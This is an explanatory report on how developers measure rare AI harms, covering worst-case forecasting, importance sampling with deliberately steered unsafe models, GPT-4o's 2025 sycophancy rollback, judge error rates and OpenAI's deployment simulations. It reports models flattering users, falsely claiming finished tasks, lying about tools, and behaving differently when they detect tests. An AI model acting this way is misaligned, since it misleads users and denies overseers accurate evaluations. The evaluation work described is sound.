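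Jones and colleagues tested this method mostly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote the requests. They used at most 1,000 queries to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and they report 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high.

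They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − q(x₁)) · (1 − q(x₂)) · … · (1 − q(xₙ))

This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each query. The result was sometimes high even though no individual query was especially risky, as in System A. The forecast of the worst single query is more relevant to someone worried about System B.

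To save computation, most of the experiments tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence and ignored other ways of giving the same instructions. When the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, the top scores still often fell close to a straight line, with some noise.

In one experiment without an attacker, they generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often each prompt led Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error for the worst prompt was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This experiment is closer to normal use than requests for poisons are, but answering a multiple-choice question is still very different from spontaneously abusing a student.

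A fit to ten queries is sensitive to which ten happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones. The method could fail badly on something like System B. If the unusual conversations are missing from the test and behave quite differently from the rest, the fitted line describes only the usual ones, and extending it will not predict the unusual ones.

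### Sampling from a deliberately worse model

Extrapolation first requires measuring q for individual inputs, which takes a very large number of replies when q is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first did this by direct sampling. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals, to five small open models and drew 10,000 replies to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B generated a single reply by always taking the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

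An automated judge classified the replies, and with so many samples even a very good judge could distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply. But only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had a flagged reply, so the judge cannot have wrongly flagged more than roughly 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's replies. Unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's replies, most of Llama's increase must be real.

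Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to get similar estimates with far fewer replies. They sampled from a model that fails more often and corrected for the difference.

1. Build an unsafe version of the model by adding a steering vector to its activations, so that harmful replies become common.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the original, either by blending the two models' token probabilities or by letting the unsafe one write only the first few tokens.
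3. Choose the strength of the steering and the blend on a small part of the requests, so that the estimates vary as little as possible.
4. Draw k replies from the unsafe version and have the judge mark each one as harmful (h = 1) or not (h = 0).
5. Weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it, and take the average.

If p is the original model and u the unsafe version, the estimate is

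q(x) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | x) / u(yᵢ | x)

Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so half the time. About 250 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are then harmful. In the simplest case, each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, so importance sampling counts it as 1/5,000 of a harmful reply. The weighted total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's true rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no harmful replies in 500 tries with the original. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the large-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

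The result most relevant to Gemini is that small changes of wording can greatly change the probability of eliciting a harmful reply. The team had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For Phi-4, a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated elicitation probability of about 5 in a trillion, and one paraphrase raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. If rewording a short request can have that much effect, a stray word from a web page at the end of a long conversation could plausibly have made an abusive reply far more likely than in other homework sessions.

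These rates can't be applied to homework conversations. The 74% measures resistance to misuse over thousands of attempts, and none of the experiments show how often a model produces abuse that nobody requested. Angell and colleagues did include some harmless questions, 20 leading ones to test for sycophancy and 20 to test for made-up facts, but they chose questions likely to produce those faults. They note that a typical safe prompt has a negligible chance of producing either, and they leave modelling ordinary users to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single prompts, whereas Gemini's abusive reply came after about 20 questions.

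### Other rare-event methods from 2026

Some of these restrictions matter less now. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that only requires sending prompts and reading the replies, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a 1-in-10,000 event, it finds the worst tenth of a set of random prompts, generates more prompts like those, and finds the worst tenth again. Four rounds reach the 1-in-10,000 level because each keeps only a tenth of the prompts. A few hundred replies can be enough.

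Eshra and colleagues measured several behaviours in open models, including degenerate repetition, the kind of failure Gemini showed when it repeated the same four words 86 times. But their prompts came from a program that converts random numbers into tokens, and few people would type anything similar. They warn against treating the results as rates of these behaviours in real use.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted techniques that physicists use to study rare molecular events. Their program repeatedly cuts a reply short, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change in a way that favours unusual text. It estimates the probability of complete replies, with error bars, which matter when an estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. So far they have used it to measure how often a very small model writes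 children's stories that are hard to read.

An estimate of zero is especially dangerous because a developer could easily mistake it for proof of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that some methods return exactly zero when they find no input that triggers the event, while others tend to overestimate. The best method in its tests depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised, so the paper recommends choosing a method according to how bad each kind of mistake would be. For a chatbot that might tell a suicidal person to die, it is better to overestimate. The tests used models with at most four layers and estimated the probability of a single token.

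The methods in these papers let a developer estimate much smaller probabilities than before and say more about how uncertain those estimates are. None of them starts from a realistic sample of ordinary conversations. Replaying real traffic does, but it cannot measure how often events happen if they are as rare as the Gemini reply may be.

### Replaying the conversation

Google could have run a more direct test by restoring the Gemini conversation up to the last prompt and having the same model answer that prompt 10,000 times. If Gemini resembled System B and this was the unusual kind of input, about 5,000 of the answers would have been abusive. If Gemini resembled System A, the chance of even one abusive answer would have been only 18%.

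A high count would have warranted a second round of tests, some with the stray word "Listen" removed and others with similar text added to different homework sessions. If removing "Listen" had stopped the abuse, the tendency would have been real but so narrow that hardly anyone else would have encountered it. If the abuse had appeared in many sessions with badly pasted text, many students would have been at risk, because people often paste text badly.

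Google told CBS News that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs, so it may have run tests of this kind. It has not published any, and outsiders can no longer run them because Google has since replaced the model.

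## When the failure is common and the measurements miss it: GPT-4o in 2025

OpenAI could not describe GPT-4o's failure as an isolated incident, as Google could with Gemini's message to the student, because the April 2025 update changed how the model treated users in general. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has not published the share of replies that were too flattering, but the elicitation probability must have been high on a wide range of ordinary inputs.

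Releasing such a model was unusual. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and this was the one it withdrew. But such releases may not have been very rare. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

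### From release to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update over April 24 and 25. Altman said it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining almost at once. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit post in which the chatbot called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

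Some of the replies could have done harm. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken describes a Reddit user who said they told ChatGPT about their decision to stop taking medication and it answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another user who said that after an hour of conversation GPT-4o "began insisting that I am a divine messenger from God".

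These examples come from users' own posts, and some of the users were testing the chatbot. The question about the cereal cafe was mocking, and VentureBeat mentions someone who only pretended to have paranoid delusions. But a person who sincerely believed these bad ideas could have typed the same words, and the chatbot had no way to tell the difference. The tests are therefore good evidence about how it would have treated a sincere user.

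By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap and started restoring an earlier version on Monday. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. Mikhail Parakhin, who had run Bing during its own troubles, pointed out that prompting could not undo sycophancy that fine-tuning had put into the weights. OpenAI similarly wrote months later that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in training. The second premise is much easier to accept here than in Grok's case, because the company changed the model and the model's behaviour changed.

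### How separate improvements produced flattery

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

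A simplified version of the reward shows how this could happen. Let w be the weight of the thumbs signal:

reward = (1 − w) · primary score + w · thumbs score

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply gets a primary score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
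|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery over candour once w passes one third. If w starts at 0.10 and two changes each add 0.15, a developer who tests them separately will see no problem, because each change alone raises w only to 0.25. Together they raise it to 0.40. The real interaction was probably more complicated, since memory and fresher data are not reward signals. OpenAI said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

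OpenAI called all this an early assessment. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams that examined the update found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first statement described learning from thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping its models, while its later account presented the ratings as an additional reward signal in this update.

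Research on other models suggests that sycophancy does not come only from user ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from pretraining and from the example answers used in the first stage of fine-tuning.

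These results are compatible with OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues asked where a model's usual level of sycophancy comes from, while OpenAI had to explain a sudden rise between two versions of a finished model. The models Yang and colleagues studied also learned from curated comparisons, and a developer who relies heavily on live ratings from millions of users could get a much larger effect. The size of the effect also depends on the test. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much more often a model endorses an option after the user claims to have settled on it. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, preference training increased this effect from 19 to 42 points.

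### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations test a candidate model's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness with fixed sets of questions. The April results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI was still working on a sycophancy evaluation, though Anthropic had built one in 2022.

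A small test can detect a fault this common. If one reply in ten was too flattering, a random sample of 100 replies would contain about ten such replies, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 30,000. OpenAI only had to check a small number of replies for excessive flattery, which involves few of the statistical difficulties of estimating how often Gemini writes abuse.

The safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users but also included high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model can answer those well and still congratulate someone on stopping their medication. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and made-up facts, but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

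OpenAI ran A/B tests on a handful of versions with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In these tests, some users get a new version, and the company compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two side-by-side replies, and patterns of use. The version known internally as HH did best. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

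The only warning came from people who talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these expert testers thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the testers had identified the fault and OpenAI's account understates what the company knew.

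OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The testers' complaint concerned something no other check measured, so the good results elsewhere were not a reason to discount it. This was harder to see at the time, because testers who spend their days with a chatbot will often dislike some change to it, and a company that stopped every time would release very little.

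### What users' approval measures

The A/B test could not independently check the training signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it counted the same kind of rating. A model trained towards replies that people rate highly will probably get high ratings whether or not its advice has improved. A favourable average shows only that the model does well on what the company measured, in this case users' immediate approval.

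Users can prefer a chatbot that gives them worse advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half the participants got a version that endorsed their actions, and half got one that disapproved. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to return, so a company choosing between the two versions by an A/B test on these ratings would have released the sycophantic one.

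The comparison had no neutral chatbot, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so part of the difference may come from the effect of being told off. Another limit is that the main outcomes were ratings and intentions after a single conversation. But people also preferred the sycophantic version in experiments where they read a single reply to an imagined conflict.

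Some users enjoyed the new GPT-4o's warm tone, which is a legitimate preference. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that some found its outgoing, emoji-filled style inspiring, particularly for brainstorming. But people's preference for a chatbot doesn't always show that it is doing what they want. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic version as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They seem to have wanted an honest opinion and believed they were getting one. A system that exploits this mistake is not doing what they legitimately want, even if many of them press the thumbs-up button.

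### GPT-4o after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, consider an early testing phase for volunteers and announce even subtle changes. It has kept the last promise at least some of the time. Its *Model Release Notes*, for example, announce a small change in January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 more conversational. The promise to block launches is harder to check because blocked launches usually leave no public trace.

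The rollback was only a partial remedy, because OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG, that was among those Altman had described as too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot explain most of these cases, because it was available for only four days and the newspaper describes people returning to the chatbot daily throughout the spring and summer. The cases don't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway, but they suggest that the less conspicuous sycophancy of other versions mattered more than the April update.

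According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained GPT-5, the August replacement for GPT-4o, directly against sycophancy by scoring replies for it and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, though OpenAI did not give the underlying rates. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, some of the gain could come from GPT-5 learning what that grader misses, much as HH had learned what earned a thumbs-up.

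Outside tests support at least part of the improvement. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, but many users wanted it back. The company restored it for paying subscribers, who said they preferred its warmth. In September OpenAI began testing a system that could switch sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model partway through, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). A month later Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and pointed them to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o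 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Some of them began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Sycophancy across models

Other chatbots also agreed too readily. Besides their experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people. The difference is larger than it sounds, because the underlying figures appear to be percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and The Decoder gives the models' scores as 38 to 55 points higher. The average model therefore endorsed the action nearly nine times out of ten.

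The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community decided that they were. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure for comparison is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, and individual readers would sometimes have disagreed with it. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and it is hard to find an innocent explanation for that result.

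Other tests measure whether a model abandons its answer under pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which simply asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. These scores depend heavily on the details of the test. Turning a user's assertion into a question can change the result substantially, and many of the tests use automated judges that have often not been compared with human judgement.

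Parikh avoided automated judges by asking 106 models for a yes or no on 20 personal decisions. Half were matters of taste, such as what to name a cat, and half were more consequential, such as choosing between job offers. Adding "right?" to the user's preferred option made older models slightly more likely to agree than a neutral question did, and made many newer models less likely to agree. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 percentage points more often, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. This looks like progress, but the older models also became less likely to agree when the comparison was with a different neutral question.

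The newer models also resisted only a very narrow range of wordings. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. One GPT-5.6 model agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after the user claimed to have settled. These figures are not harm rates, since agreeing about a cat's name does no harm. They show how a developer could train a model to pass a particular sycophancy test and still leave much of the sycophancy in place. Parikh recommends changing the wording of the test with each new release.

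### Whether the quick reversal is reassuring

OpenAI started the rollback three days after the update had reached everyone. Within a week it published a detailed account of its mistakes, which Willison compared to a good report on a service outage. On the optimistic reading, this is how deployment should work. No set of tests will anticipate every fault, so a company should watch what happens after a release and reverse it quickly if necessary. A fault that affects everyone also shows up faster than one that appears only in unusual conversations.

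Users found the fault before OpenAI acted. They posted many examples on social media over the weekend, while the company was still monitoring its own signals and user feedback. This weakens the optimistic reading but doesn't entirely defeat it, since listening to users is part of monitoring a product. The stronger evidence against it is that OpenAI's own testers had noticed something wrong before the release, and the company went ahead despite their warning.

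The speed was also due in large part to how crude the flattery was. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". GG supports this point, reporting that Altman and other leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had, and that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Users could easily see that praise for a soggy cereal cafe was absurd, but someone who receives plausible praise for a plausible idea has no reason to post a screenshot.

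OpenAI has since begun testing new models before release by replaying real conversations. This could reveal a change as large as HH's, provided the graders check for flattery.

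## What low average harm rates measure

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in OpenAI's replayed conversations, but general flattery was not one of them. The two closest categories were replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs and replies that encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot. Praise for an idea like a soggy cereal cafe would probably not count as either.

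A harm rate depends on which conversations are counted, as well as on which harms. The figures for GPT-5.4 come from the conversations of ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use them to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and everything that other companies build on the model. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening problem may well choose a temporary chat, so the harm rate could be different in the excluded conversations.

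A harm rate needs a unit, such as the reply, the conversation or the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Small rates per reply add up for regular users. If one reply in 100,000 is harmful and the risk is the same for everyone, a person who gets 30 replies a day has about a 10% chance of receiving a harmful one within a year.

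Finally, someone or something has to judge which replies are harmful.

### When false alarms outnumber harmful replies

The judge is usually another language model, because people cannot read a million conversations. Let θ be the true harm rate, r the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

measured rate = r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

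Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful replies but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000.

| | Replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,090 |

This judge classifies 99.9% of replies correctly, but the harm rate it measures is 11 times the true rate, and 11 out of 12 of its flags are false alarms.

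Social media companies have the same problem when they estimate how much of what people see breaks the rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system Pinterest runs every day in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They calculate that when 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Missed violations distort the estimate less, since a judge that misses a tenth of violations lowers the measured rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false alarms.

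If r and f are known, a standard formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge. For rare harms, that uncertainty can overwhelm the estimate. In the example above, a developer who believed that f was 0.9 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would estimate twice the true harm rate, and one who believed it was 1.1 in 1,000 would get a negative rate. People would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless replies to estimate f to within a tenth of its value.

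Having people read the 1,090 flagged replies and discard the mistakes takes much less work. But this doesn't find the harmful replies that the judge missed, and some judges miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that handle transactions, notes that no correction is possible when the judge flags nothing. A rate near zero from such a judge is very weak evidence of the true rate. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges a related weakness in ChatGPT's filters. When they failed to block something, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was.

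Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether chatbot replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, with instructions that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but they do not give its error rates. The judge flagged 3.7 replies in 100,000 for unsafe help towards self-harm, so it wrongly flagged at most that many, far fewer than the judge in the example. The limit on false alarms is looser for harassment, where it flagged 63.4 replies in 100,000. Neither figure limits how many harmful replies the judge overlooked.

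### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. The judge then checks that reply for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI repeats the measurement on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate the forecasts were.

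Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They analysed the three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and finalised a second set of forecasts before looking at the results. The table shows flagged replies per 100,000 for 12 of the 20 categories.

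| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task that it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
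| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help towards self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Most of the forecasts are close. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 7 or 15. The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. Across the three later releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's older test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right.

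The method looks less impressive when compared with simply assuming that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Because the same judge produced the forecasts and the final figures, a good match shows that the simulation can predict what the judge will flag. If the judge misses some kind of abuse in the simulation, it will also miss it after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

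The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browsing tool to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that the model and the kind of conversation were the same as in real use. Large errors remained, so they came from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live service, which they have since corrected.

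So a difference in software that no user would notice may have changed a model's rate of misbehavior by a factor of 20. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but it is also a reason to doubt that a harm rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

Realism is harder to achieve when the model works with files, websites and other tools, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to prevent. In experiments with coding agents, OpenAI had a second model imitate the tools. When this second model had access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time and records of earlier tool responses, a judge trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that a simulation with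 more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol, another OpenAI model.

### What the simulation can miss

Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that were not already on the list. They calculated that their search of 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 should detect any new kind that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average. They assumed that an automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, and the chance of fewer than ten cases when 20 are expected is 0.5%. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

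The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. The assumption about the audit is hard to check, because calculator hacking, which arrived with GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of misbehaviour known to have appeared during the period. The audit would have found it before the release, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and the audit might not do as well with subtler misbehaviour.

The researchers write that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance is about 10%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times daily. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, similar to the rare-event methods that others have tried on smaller models. Even this would not help if a new product feature led to conversations unlike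 any in the old records.

The simulation could also miss failures like Bing's, because it replaces only the last reply, and everything before that comes from an older model that was probably behaving well. If a new model tended to turn slightly sour at the fifth reply and openly hostile by the tenth, the replayed conversations would contain the old model's fifth reply, and the hostility could not build up. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. But that result concerns common faults, and a rare escalation of this kind could easily have been absent from the sample.

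### Why models recognise ordinary tests

Developers usually test a model on prompts that people or other models have written for the purpose, and models can tell that these are tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts from several sources to GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% from the simulation.

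Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. People who write tests want a clear result, so they tend to write tidy, self-contained tasks. A test of whether a model will scheme also has to offer it an opportunity to scheme, which ordinary requests, such as those for recipes, rarely do. The few real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments.

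A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 26.8% of runs on a set of scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. OpenAI notes elsewhere that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a lower failure rate in the test than in use.

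The choice of prompts usually raises the measured harm rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* says that the company built its mental health tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, so the error rates do not represent average use. In one such test, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 92% of the time, up from 27% for the previous version. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't mean that 8% of distressed users get a bad reply.

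### Public conversations and users' reactions

Outsiders cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

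The old conversations worked surprisingly well. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for faults that involve tools or long tasks as for other faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they would be a poor place to look for failures in long conversations, such as Gemini's message to the student or Bing's arguments.

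Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate scenarios to bring out serious misbehaviour, and for these the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that a model's everyday behaviour predicts how it will act when the stakes are high. The researchers also suggest that common faults, such as overconfidence or poor judgement about what to refuse, may largely determine the scores on both tests. When a model has many mild faults, a rare and serious one can easily go unnoticed in its overall score.

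All these methods work best when somebody already knows what to count. To look for unknown faults, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used a model to search real conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset, and then to assess whether ChatGPT had caused it. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user had felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and repeatedly insisted that there had been none nearby. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have meant only some cells, and the user reported losing all their data.

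Searching for upset users should work well for finding insults and threats, because people tend to react to them, but badly for finding flattery, which makes people feel better, at least for a while.

### Vulnerable users and the replies they get

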